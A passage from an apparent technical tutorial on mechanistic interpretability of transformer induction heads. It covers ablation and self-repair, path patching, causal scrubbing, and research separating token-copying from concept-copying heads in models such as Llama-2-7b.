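| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
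| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the ablation slightly increased the correct name's lead, so anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the retrieval heads were useless or mildly harmful. Self-repair offset less of the loss in the larger models, but even at 12 billion parameters it offset about a third of the removed contribution.

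The last column is also an imperfect measure of the heads' importance. At 2.8B it is twice the direct contribution, because holding some heads fixed changes what later components do. These experiments also use names in fixed sentence templates and remove groups of heads, so the exact percentages may not apply to single heads on random-token tasks. Still, a small effect from one ablation is weak evidence that a head doesn't matter.

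The term "self-repair" can suggest that the model detects the damage and switches on a backup. Ahmad and colleagues argue for a simpler explanation, in which later components always push against the signal and push less when it weakens. They found that a later component's contribution to the answer changed roughly in a straight line as they varied the signal:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

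Here $\gamma_r$ is the strength of component $r$'s response to the signal. A component with a negative value works against the signal, and the researchers call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task fitted the line, and all seven were counterweights.

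This explanation fits the weaker suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured, but it is less clear that it covers every kind of backup. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 components for weights that promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so the high proportion of counterweights among them may not be typical.

The same response could also reduce the effect of patching, because a later head may suppress "oak" when a clean output raises it in the corrupt run. The suppressing heads in the name task attend back to the predicted word in the prompt, so this seems more likely when "oak" is still in the corrupt prompt than when the researcher has resampled the whole first copy.

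One way to avoid underestimating a head is to report its direct logit contribution in the normal run alongside the effect of ablating it. Another is to hold later heads at their original outputs during the ablation, as Gupta and colleagues did.

A third control is to ablate heads in groups. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating one induction head had little effect on a model's ability to detect patterns, while ablating more than three effectively disabled that ability. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, the five best-known induction heads in GPT-2 small accounted for 60.8% of the gain from repetition, while the full group of 30 accounted for nearly all of it. Removing the other 25 one at a time had almost no effect. Removing many heads can also break a model in general, so group ablations especially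 need matched control groups.

### A short checklist

1. Put the hook before the output matrix, and check that patching a clean output into the same clean run changes nothing.
2. Measure log-probability or logit difference, and make sure the model can do the task.
3. Choose the heads, freeze the list, and then measure their effects on prompts with new tokens and gaps.
4. Compare the heads with many control sets from the same layers, changed in the same way.
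5. Test the same heads on a task that the model can do without copying.
6. For ablation, use at least two kinds of replacement, taken from prompts that don't repeat.
7. For patching, check that an output from a prompt with a different answer promotes that answer instead.
8. Before dismissing a head, look at its direct contribution and ablate it together with similar heads.

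## Finding the earlier heads that make the match possible

In the sequence "lamp seven grid oak verb lamp seven grid", patching at position 8 finds the induction head that writes "oak" but misses the earlier head that marked position 4 as the token after "grid". To find the earlier head, a researcher has to patch at other positions or trace the connection from one head to another.

### Locating previous-token heads

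The usual first step is to look for heads that attend one position back, called previous-token heads. If we plot a head's attention with a row for each current position and a column for each attended position, a previous-token head shows a line just below the main diagonal. Gonon and colleagues found this pattern in the first layer of a small model they trained to match and copy, while the second-layer heads attended to the token after the match. We can turn the pattern into a score by averaging a head's attention from each position to the one before it.

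A high score doesn't prove that a later head uses what this head writes, but patching at positions in the first copy can test that. The corrupt prompt should differ from the clean one only in the matching token, as in "lamp seven pipe oak verb lamp seven grid". If patching in a head's clean output at position 4 makes "oak" more likely, the head wrote something there that helps the model predict "oak".

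Searching separately for the two kinds of head is worthwhile. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* screened Pythia 1B separately for previous-token heads and for heads selective for induction. The two sets did not overlap, and ablating either set nearly eliminated the model's already poor copying.

Even if patching at position 4 makes "oak" more likely, it doesn't show why, because the patched output stays in the residual stream, where every later component at that position can use it. An induction head might have found its match, or an MLP layer might have responded to the change and some other head copied the result.

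### Path patching, step by step

Path patching restores one connection at a time. An earlier head can affect a later one through its query, its key or its value. As *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, the first two change where the later head attends, and the third changes what it copies. In the textbook circuit, the previous-token head feeds the induction head's key at position 4. To test this connection:

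1. Run the clean and corrupt prompts and store every head's output.
2. Run the corrupt prompt again with the previous-token head's clean output at position 4. Hold all the other heads before the induction head at their corrupt outputs. Stop at the induction head and record the key it computes for position 4.
3. Start a new corrupt run in which the previous-token head keeps its corrupt output. Change only the induction head's key at position 4, replacing it with the one from step 2.
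4. Let the induction head recompute its attention and output, let all later layers respond, and measure the change in the logit of "oak".

In step 3, the induction head's query and values stay as they were, and no other head receives the restored mark, so any increase in "oak" must come through this one key. In step 2, the researcher also has to choose whether to recompute or freeze the MLP layers between the two heads. Recomputing them includes indirect routes through an MLP, while freezing them isolates the direct connection.

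The same procedure works for the query and the value, but the corrupt prompt has to suit the connection being tested. With "pipe" in place of "grid", the induction head barely attends to position 4, so changing the value there would have little effect even if an earlier head had contributed to it. To test values, it's better to keep the match and replace "oak" with "milk".

### How much the textbook circuit explains

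In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues extended a simpler version of the method, which they credit to a 2022 paper by Kevin Wang and colleagues, so that it could test a whole explanation at once. An explanation here is a list of the paths that matter. They kept the real text on those paths and fed a different, randomly chosen text into all the other paths that lead to the induction heads. If the list is complete, the model's predictions shouldn't change.

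This requires a separate copy of an earlier head for each place its output goes. The same first-layer head can then receive the real text when it feeds an induction head's key and the other text when it feeds the value.

They measured how much the loss changed on each token, ignoring the sign, and compared it with the change when the induction heads received only the other text:

$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{original}}\rvert}{\mathbb{E}\,\lvert L_{\text{no induction}} - L_{\text{original}}\rvert}$$

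An explanation scores 100% if the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% if it does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Head 0.0 was the previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads. The test data were the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 web texts, not random tokens. The researchers started with the textbook circuit and then let more first-layer heads contribute:

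| Input to the induction heads | Textbook version | Explained | Broader version | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The attended token, directly | 64.1% | The same token, also through first-layer heads | 86.2% |
| Query | The current token, directly | 48.7% | The same token, also through first-layer heads | 72.6% |
| Key | The previous-token head only | 53.3% | The preceding token, through any first-layer head | 55.8% |
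| All three | | 28.2% | | 48.6% |

The broader version works better for values and queries because several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The induction heads evidently learned to use both this copy and the original.

The key barely improved, which suggested that tokens further back mattered too. Letting queries and keys draw on a window of three tokens raised the total to 55.2%. Head 1.5 also copied some tokens, such as names, simply because they had appeared before, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". Finally, to allow for this, they let the attended token itself influence the head's key, which raised the total to 73.5%.

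A list can score a high percentage and still leave out components that are involved. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components, where a list of just over half of them would be enough to predict every outcome.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues worked, had already tested the same circuit in 2022 with a more general method. Redwood's *Causal Scrubbing* treats an explanation as a claim about which activations we can replace with values from other inputs without changing the model's behaviour. The experimenter replaces everything that is irrelevant according to the explanation and measures how much the model's performance drops.

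The results for this circuit appeared in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. The model had the same architecture and head numbers as the one in the 2023 paper. The researchers tested only positions where the current token was of a kind that induction tends to help with. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The percentages below show how much of that 0.053 difference each explanation recovered:

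| Explanation | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, with attention patterns from an unrelated text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The previous-token head and the heads that attend to copies of the current token run normally | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
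| Heads that attend to copies of the current token behave as if they attended only to the current one | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The same, with allowance for the previous-token head's exceptions | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The version that recovered 91% lets several heads run normally without explaining what they do, so it isn't necessarily the best explanation. The last version recovers slightly less, but its claims are more specific. Its exceptions are cases where the previous-token head doesn't attend one position back. In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I".

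The scores of 28% and 35% for the textbook circuit are not directly comparable. The 2023 test covered all tokens and counted every change in loss as an error. The 2022 test used selected tokens, and increases in loss on some could cancel decreases on others. But in both tests, the textbook circuit left out most of what the induction heads did, and adding a three-token window helped.

The textbook circuit may still be a good account of copying random tokens. Both experiments used ordinary text, where a head like 1.5 can be useful in other ways. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer solely to look up labels listed in its prompt. Its weights closely matched the textbook circuit, with the first head attending one position back and the second matching on what the first had retrieved.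 Models trained on varied text seem to learn the same basic mechanism and then add to it.

### Matching on longer prefixes

To match two tokens, an induction head needs more information in both its key and its query. At the first "oak", one earlier head must record "grid" and another must record "seven". At the second "grid", an earlier head must also add "seven" to the query. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), small attention-only models with three heads per layer learned to predict a token from the two before it, while models with a single head did no better than predicting using only the previous token.

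*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can give some weight to partial matches of a longer context, combining evidence from shorter and longer matches. The small models trained for the paper did this when their inputs had no start token.

Pretrained models provide similar evidence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reports that some seemingly redundant induction heads in GPT-2 small differ in the length of the prefix they respond to. Saanum (2025) found that some heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B use the context before the matched token when several successors are available.

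A small change to the corrupt prompt would test for this. The prompt "lamp frog grid oak verb lamp seven grid" keeps the one-token match and breaks only the longer one. If restoring an earlier head's output at position 4 raises the model's score for "oak" here, the model must be using more than "grid" to find the match.

### Matching through position

A model could also find the answer by position, without marking "oak". An early head at the second "grid" could attend to the first "grid" and copy its position, 3. A later head could turn this into a query for position 4 and copy the token there. This circuit doesn't need a previous-token head, but it needs some way to get from position 3 to position 4.

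Path patching can distinguish the possibilities, because each circuit relies on different connections:

| How the model finds "oak" | Where the earlier heads write | Input they affect |
|---|---|---|
| By matching "grid" | Position 4 | Key |
| By matching "seven grid" | Positions 4 and 8 | Key and query |
| By looking up a position | Position 8 | Query |

Neither of Redwood's experiments was a good test for positional matching. Their model supplied position information directly to queries and keys but not to values, so a head could not easily copy a position for later use. Many other models, including GPT-2, add position information to the residual stream, where a head can copy it.

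### Many heads in parallel

Larger models spread the work over many heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B, or roughly 30, had prefix-matching scores of at least 0.3. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), zeroing all the heads identified as induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models to chance on a synthetic sequence task. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, perhaps because some induction heads had not been identified or the model had another way to do the task.

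Path patching is harder when many induction heads use the same previous-token head. If 30 of them do, restoring its connection to just one may have almost no effect. The experimenter can instead restore its connections to all 30 at once, and then test smaller groups.

### Nudging a single token

We can also look for the circuit without choosing any heads in advance. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, slightly shrank the input vector of one token in a repeated random sequence, usually by 5%, and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. Each copy of the sequence had 64 tokens.

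In the five-token example, this is like nudging the first "oak", at position 4. Apart from the change at "oak" itself, the largest response at the end of the model would be at position 8, the second "grid", where the model predicts "oak". In the 64-token sequences, the response peaked 63 positions after the nudged token, just before that token repeated. Luick found this in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2-XL.

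The peak also moved as the signal passed through the layers. In Gemma's early layers, the largest response was 64 positions after the nudged token, at that token's second copy. This was already true in the first layer, so a single layer was enough to produce it. The peak then shifted back by one position, mostly between about layers 15 and 20 of 26. The shift was similarly smooth in GPT-2-XL, but in Llama the peak moved back and forth several times before settling.

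These results show roughly where induction develops but not which heads produce it. Attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the final response in Gemma, probably because MLP layers build on information that attention has already moved to a position. The copies were also always the same distance apart, so the final peak alone can't rule out a head that only attends a fixed number of positions back.

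### How far researchers have traced the circuit in large models

In models with billions of parameters, the evidence is much less complete for the full circuit than for induction heads themselves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Olsson and colleagues' evidence from large models as primarily behavioural. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, write that researchers still lack tools for understanding why a head attends to a particular token.

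Path patching works at this scale. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, used it on Gemma-2 9B with prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the examples imply the answer 7. They first found late heads that attended from the final equals sign to the earlier answers. They then patched paths into the value input of one of these heads and identified three earlier heads, each attending from an answer to the equals sign just before it.

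Replacing the outputs of six of the late heads with their outputs on ordinary addition reduced accuracy from 86% to zero, and the model went back to answering 6. Doing the same to six random heads had little effect. Ye and colleagues found the same groups of heads in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

This looks like an induction circuit, but the later heads read the previous-token heads' output through their values instead of their keys. That output carries information about the unexpected "+1". This result is good evidence that previous-token heads feed later heads in large models, but it doesn't establish how those models match random tokens.

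Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, came closer to the textbook circuit. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". Their method splits the residual stream into features, directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. If $v_f$ and $v_g$ are feature directions and $a_f$ and $b_g$ are their strengths at the current and attended positions, most of the attention score before softmax is a sum over pairs:

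$$\sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\; v_f^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_g$$

The largest terms show which features made the head attend where it did. One set of heads carried information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it activated features for "last token was Aunt". Later heads then attended from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" carried features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing those features from the later heads' keys made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

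Kamath and colleagues had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads were compensating. They left the role of position for future work. Their example also uses real names, so it can't distinguish matching on the token "Aunt" from matching on the word's meaning.

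The newest of these studies, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), found induction heads in every layer of the same model. Its tool can list the heads that attend most strongly between any two positions. In one passage, the study used the tool to find an earlier head that wrote exactly the features a later head's key was using. This is K-composition in a large model, but the later head wasn't a copying head.

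None of these studies traces random-token copying head by head in a model with billions of parameters. Llama-2-7b would be a practical model to try, since Feucht and colleagues have already ranked its heads by token copying score. A researcher could take the top 16 heads and restore each earlier head's connection to all of their keys at once. This would take at most 992 path patches for each pair of prompts, because only heads in the first 31 layers can feed a head in a later layer.

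## Telling the copying of tokens from the copying of word meanings

A model can copy a random sequence only one token at a time, but it could copy a real word in two ways. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "cardinals" into "card" and "inals". To repeat the word, the model could copy the two tokens in turn, or retrieve a representation of the whole word and generate the tokens from that. Both methods produce the same text, so we can't tell from the output which one the model used.

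Feucht and colleagues took this idea from psychology. In the dual-route model of reading, people can either convert letters into sounds or recognise a whole word and go straight to its meaning. Some of the evidence comes from patients with brain injuries. One, described in 1966, read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could still access the meanings of words whose letters he could no longer read.

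The researchers looked for a similar division among attention heads. Token induction heads would copy the next token, and concept induction heads would copy a whole word. They use "concept" to mean a word or name that spans several tokens, which is much narrower than the everyday sense.

### Why the first token is not enough

The token copying score measures how much a head's clean output raises the probability of the next token. Suppose we applied it to a real word, with the clean prompt "lamp seven grid cardinals lamp seven grid". A head that copies single tokens would raise the probability of "card", and so would a head that carries the whole word, because "card" is the first token of "cardinals". Feucht and colleagues computed this score but set it aside because either kind of head could do well on it.

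The second token is more informative, provided the patch goes in before the word begins. Leaving out the newline between the copies, the two prompts could be:

| Prompt | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | lamp seven grid card inals | lamp seven grid card |
| Corrupt | frog ten pipe milk jar | lamp seven grid card |

The researcher takes one head's output at the second "grid" in the clean run, inserts it at "grid" in the corrupt run, and measures the probability of "inals" one position later, at "card". An ideal token induction head writes "card" at "grid", which doesn't help in the corrupt run because "card" is already in the prompt. A head that writes something about the whole word could help the model predict "inals".

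Patching at "card" instead would also pick out token induction heads, because in the clean run such a head could match the earlier "card" and copy "inals" directly.

### The concept copying score

For a word or name with tokens $c_1 \ldots c_m$, the score is the average rise in the probability of $c_2$:

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left( P\!\left(c_2 \,\middle|\, a^{(l,h)}_{\text{clean}} \xrightarrow{\;x'_n\;} p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) - P\!\left(c_2 \,\middle|\, p_{\text{corrupt}}\right) \right)$$

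As before, $x'_n$ is the last random token of the second copy ("grid" in the example). The set $\mathcal{C}$ holds 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of statements such as "Paul Chambers plays bass". Feucht and colleagues used these names rather than ordinary words, but their earlier work suggested that models treat the two similarly.

The effects are very small. In Llama-2-7b, head 14.1 has the highest score, 0.0011, meaning that patching it raises the probability of the second token by about a tenth of a percentage point. The second-highest score is roughly a tenth as large.

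The design is also biased against heads in late layers. A head's output at "grid" can affect the prediction at "card" only if a head in a later layer attends back to "grid" and carries the information forward. A head in the last layer must therefore score zero, whatever it copies, and heads in the layers just below have few chances to score well.

This could partly explain why the top concept heads sit in earlier layers than the top token copying heads. The two scores are negatively correlated in three of the four models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, which Feucht and colleagues take as evidence of two distinct roles. But some of this pattern would probably appear even if late heads also carried whole words, because the concept score would miss them.

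### The random-token baseline

A head could raise "inals" without treating "cardinals" as a unit, for example by copying the next few tokens as a list, whatever they are. To test this, Feucht and colleagues replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in the second random token. In all four models, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect for words and names. The researchers describe this as preliminary evidence that the heads copy meaningful units.

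There is a problem with this comparison, which the paper does not address. As with the token copying score, the effect depends on how likely the token was to begin with. If a head adds a small amount $\delta$ to a token's logit and leaves the other logits alone, the token's probability $p$ changes by

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta$$

After "card", the model may already consider "inals" quite likely, simply because it learned the word in training. The second token of a random sequence usually has no such advantage. The starting probabilities below are invented, but they show how much this could matter:

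| | Starting probability | $p(1-p)$ | Rise in probability from a push of 0.01 | Rise in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely word ending | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0016 | 0.008 |
| Unlikely random token | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

The head raises both logits by the same amount, but the word ending gains 1,600 times as much probability. The real gap between the two conditions is probably much smaller, because the random tokens come from shuffled documents and include commas and other common tokens. But a threefold difference in the average value of $p(1-p)$ alone could produce the reported threefold difference in effect.

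The comparison also uses only the largest effect in each condition. In Llama-2-7b, the bound is a third of head 14.1's score, or about 0.0004, more than three times the runner-up's score. The random-token effects may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound alone doesn't show that any concept head other than 14.1 has a larger effect than the top head has on random tokens.

Log-probability would be a better measure here, as the last column of the table shows. Another useful control would be a pair of tokens that often occur together without forming a word, such as "of the". If a head raised "the" after "of" as much as it raised "inals", its high concept copying score would be weak evidence that it copies whole words.

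The second-token test is therefore quite weak evidence on its own, but it is still a reasonable way to choose heads for other experiments. Those experiments don't have to rely on the same small changes in probability.

### Attending to the end of a word

If concept induction heads copy whole words, they need to attend to a position that holds information about the whole word. The first token can't hold it, because at "card" the model has not yet processed "inals", and the word could still be "cardboard". Earlier research found that models tend to gather information about a word or name at its last token.

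Feucht and colleagues tested this with a last-token matching score. They put a word of two to five tokens after the first copy of a random sequence, and ended the prompt just before the word would repeat. The score is the average attention from that final position to the last token of the word:

$$\text{LastTokenMatching}(l,h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \tilde a^{(l,h)}_{x'_n,\,c_m}$$

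Here $\tilde a$ is value-weighted attention, as in next-token matching.

In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between last-token matching and the concept copying score was 0.44, so a linear relationship accounts for about 19% of the variation. The correlation was also significant in the other three models. In one example, the tokenizer splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, the top token heads attend to "window" and the top concept heads attend to "ane".

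This fits the idea that concept heads copy whole words, but some of it could have a simpler explanation, because the second token of a two-token word is also its last. A head that found the end of "cardinals" and copied only the token "inals" could score well on both last-token matching and concept copying. The random-token baseline wouldn't rule out this head, because random tokens have no word endings for it to find. Excluding two-token words would be an easy check.

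Some heads seem to copy both tokens and word meanings. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b ranks third for token copying, but it also attends to "ane" in the "windowpane" example. Feucht and colleagues suggest that such heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, so token copying heads may develop into concept heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

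### Removing one kind of head at a time

A stronger test is to remove each group of heads and see which tasks the model does worse on. Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts with a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list that the model had to complete. In the translation version, the first list might contain "flocon" and "chiens", and the second "flake" and "dogs". In other versions, the model had to give synonyms, antonyms or capitalised words, or repeat the same English words or random tokens.

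They ranked the heads twice, by token copying score and by concept copying score, and removed more and more heads from the top of each ranking. To remove a head, they replaced its output at every position with its mean over 1,024 random documents. They ran 1,024 prompts per task and counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. For the tasks that required a different word, they excluded pairs in which both words started with the same token, so the model couldn't succeed by copying.

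The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Top token heads removed | Top concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Capitalising words | Little change | Little change |
| Translation | Little change | Large drop |
| Synonyms | Little change | Large drop |
| Antonyms | Little change | Large drop |

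Neuropsychologists call this kind of result a double dissociation. General damage to the model can't easily explain it. If removing some heads had harmed only translation, translation might have been the harder task and so the first to fail, but removing the token heads had the opposite effect. English copying survived each time, as we'd expect if either route is enough.

This partly answers the problem with the baseline. The experiment measures accuracy on the first token of an answer, so it doesn't depend on how likely the second token was to begin with. If the concept ranking only reflected likely word endings, it would be hard to explain why its top heads mattered so much for translation and so little for copying random tokens.

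The separation is less clean in other models and on shorter words:

- In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but suggest that Pythia's two kinds of copying may be "somewhat fused" because it trained on far fewer tokens than the other models.
- In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. The top of its two rankings had more heads in common than in the Llama models.
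- In Llama-3-8b, capitalisation seemed to depend on a mixture of both kinds of head.
- For single-token words, the researchers reran some tasks in Llama-2-7b with 256 prompts each. The separation was still there but weaker, and removing concept heads did less harm to French-to-English translation. Token heads may be able to help with translation when a word is only one token long.

In all four models, removing concept heads did much more damage to the tasks that involved meaning, but only three of the models could still translate without their token heads.

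Replacing a head's output at every position can also overstate its role in copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ablated heads only at the last position, because changing earlier positions could also disrupt the information that previous-token heads pass to induction heads. Repeating the list experiments with changes only at the last position would test whether the heads matter at the moment of copying or for something they do earlier in the prompt.

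Şahin and colleagues also weakened token copying by training a 1-billion-parameter model without counting its errors on any token that completed a pair already seen in the text. Its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66% lower than an ordinary model's, but concept heads still developed.

This suggests that concept heads can form without strong token copying. But training still rewarded the model for predicting the first token of a repeated word in a new context, and a concept head would help with that.

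### Paraphrasing instead of copying

Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b a literary sentence twice and let it continue, with and without its top 32 token induction heads. The intact model repeated the sentence exactly. The ablated one changed "in many cases" to "many times", left out "not without pleasure" and moved some phrases, but kept most of the meaning. The patient who read "canary" as "parrot" made a similar error, losing the exact word but keeping something close to its meaning.

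The ablated Llama-3-8b did something similar with a short piece of Python code. The original code used a loop to collect every second item in a list, and the model wrote an equivalent one-line version.

Some of the other examples are much less tidy than these. OLMo-2-7b's version of the literary sentence had the speaker rereading the poet's lines instead of their own comments. Pythia's version added that the comments were "in general, true". Pythia stayed closer to the original only when the researchers removed 16 heads instead of 32 and gave it more of the sentence to start from. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b rewrote the code correctly.

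The type of text also mattered. Given a plain list of words, the ablated Llama-2-7b started writing sentences that used them. OLMo-2-7b produced a list of language pairs, such as "English to French", and copied none of the words.

Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because removing that many produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether, so the examples show that paraphrasing can happen but not how often. A language model that can no longer copy reliably might also produce fluent text on the same subject without retrieving the meaning of each word. A larger test could measure how much meaning the outputs preserve and compare this with the results of removing 32 random heads from the same layers.

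### Moving a word between languages

Removing heads shows that a task depends on them, but not what information they carry. To find that out, Feucht and colleagues patched heads between translation prompts, following a 2024 experiment by Clément Dumas and colleagues. Each prompt gives five example translations and then a new word to translate. One prompt translates from Spanish to Italian, and the other translates a different word from Japanese to Chinese.

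The researchers took the outputs of the top concept heads at the end of the Spanish–Italian prompt and inserted them at the end of the Japanese–Chinese one. They let the model generate ten tokens and repeated the patch at each new token. There are three informative outcomes:

| What the patched heads carry | Expected output |
|---|---|
| The literal tokens of the answer | The Spanish prompt's word, in Italian |
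| The meaning of the word | The Spanish prompt's word, in Chinese |
| The output language | The Japanese prompt's word, in Italian |

In an example from the project page, Feucht and colleagues patched from a prompt that translated "niño", Spanish for "child", and the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Neither prompt contained that word, so a head that only copied tokens from the prompt could not have supplied it. In Llama-2-7b, the effect was strongest when they patched about 80 of the 1,024 heads, roughly the number at which the earlier ablations best separated translation from copying random tokens.

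This is the best evidence that concept heads carry meaning. It also rules out, for the group as a whole, the simpler explanation that the heads just copy a word's last token. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, because a group of 80 could include some that carry the word, some that help in other ways and some that do nothing. The scoring was also generous, because an output counted as correct if it contained the right answer or was part of it.

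### Heads that carry the language

Translation also requires information about which language to write in. Some of that information seems to come from function-vector heads, whose outputs help the model carry out a task shown by examples. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) explains how to build a function vector for translation by choosing a small set of heads with activation patching, averaging each head's output over many translation prompts and adding the averages. An English-to-French vector should help the model translate "loan" as "prêt".

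Feucht and colleagues repeated their patching experiment with function-vector heads, patching from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. Llama-2-7b still translated the word from the German prompt, but into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads had changed the word but not the output language.

This contrast doesn't hold for every pair of languages. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not switch the output to Italian. Function-vector patching worked best on the language set where concept patching worked worst, so the two clearest results come from different languages. The successful switch was also to English, which dominates these models' training data and may be easier to switch to than Italian.

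Concept copying heads also partly overlap with function-vector heads. In both Llama models, the top concept copying head is also the top function-vector head by a large margin. In Llama-2-7b, this is head 14.1. It may carry both the word and the task, and an average rise in the second token's probability can't separate the two. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in all four models.

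Removing function-vector heads also makes a model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms. Translation requires both the word and the task, so the ablation results alone can't show which of the two a head carries.

Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division in the translation of whole sentences. Their clean prompts gave five example translations. To remove information about the target language, they replaced these translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages. To remove the link in meaning between each sentence and its translation, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the target language.

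They patched each head's average clean output into the corrupt prompts and measured log-probability, which avoids most of the problem with the random-token baseline. In Gemma-3-12B, they compared the top 5% of heads for language with the top 5% for meaning. The overlap, measured as shared heads divided by all the heads in either set, was 0.13. For sets of equal size, this means that about 23% of the heads in each were also in the other. The sets were mostly different, but they shared more heads than the 5% or so expected by chance.

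This supports the idea that models handle language and meaning partly in different heads, but it doesn't confirm that concept induction heads carry particular words. Averaging over many prompts removes most of the information about any one sentence, so the average is closer to an instruction to preserve the meaning. In that respect, Lasnier and colleagues' heads for meaning resemble function-vector heads more than concept induction heads.

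The word "concept" causes some confusion here too. *Causality ≠ Invariance* also separates function vectors from "concept vectors" and finds that they come from different heads. In that paper, though, a concept is a relation that applies to many words, such as "antonym", and the concept vectors track this relation across different prompt formats. A head could track the relation well without carrying the meaning of "cardinals".

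### Reading meaning through the heads' weights

If concept heads copy meaning, their OV circuits should pick out meaning from whatever position they attend to. Feucht and colleagues used this idea to build a "concept lens". They added together the OV matrices of the top $k$ concept heads:

$$L_{\text{concept}} = \sum_{(l,h) \in C_k} W_O^{(l,h)} W_V^{(l,h)}$$

Multiplying this matrix by the residual stream at any position gives a rough estimate of what these heads would write if they all attended there. The project page shows the result for the token "inals" in "cardinals". Depending on the prompt, the lens produces words related to sports, Catholicism or birds. The token is the same in each case, so the difference must come from the context.

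In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) tested the lens more systematically in Llama-2-7b. They used word arithmetic, in which the vector for Athens minus the vector for Greece plus the vector for China should be close to the vector for Beijing. They put each word in a short phrase such as "She travelled to Athens", took the residual stream at its last token and multiplied it by a lens built from 80 heads. They counted an answer as correct if the right word's vector was closer to the result than that of any other word in the task.

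With the concept lens, the nearest neighbour was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% without a lens. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model itself was when given five examples. A token lens, built the same way from the top token heads, was better at changes in spelling, such as using "code", "coding" and "dance" to get "dancing". Both lenses could turn singular nouns into plurals, but only the token lens worked for verbs, perhaps because adding "s" to a verb has more to do with grammar than meaning.

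The separate lenses suggest that the two rankings pick out heads with different kinds of weights. This evidence doesn't involve the second token of a word, so the problem with the random-token baseline doesn't affect it directly. The researchers also compared both lenses with the sum of all the heads' OV matrices. The sum did worse on most tasks, but neither lens had an advantage for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. A lens made from 80 random heads in the same layers would be a useful further control.

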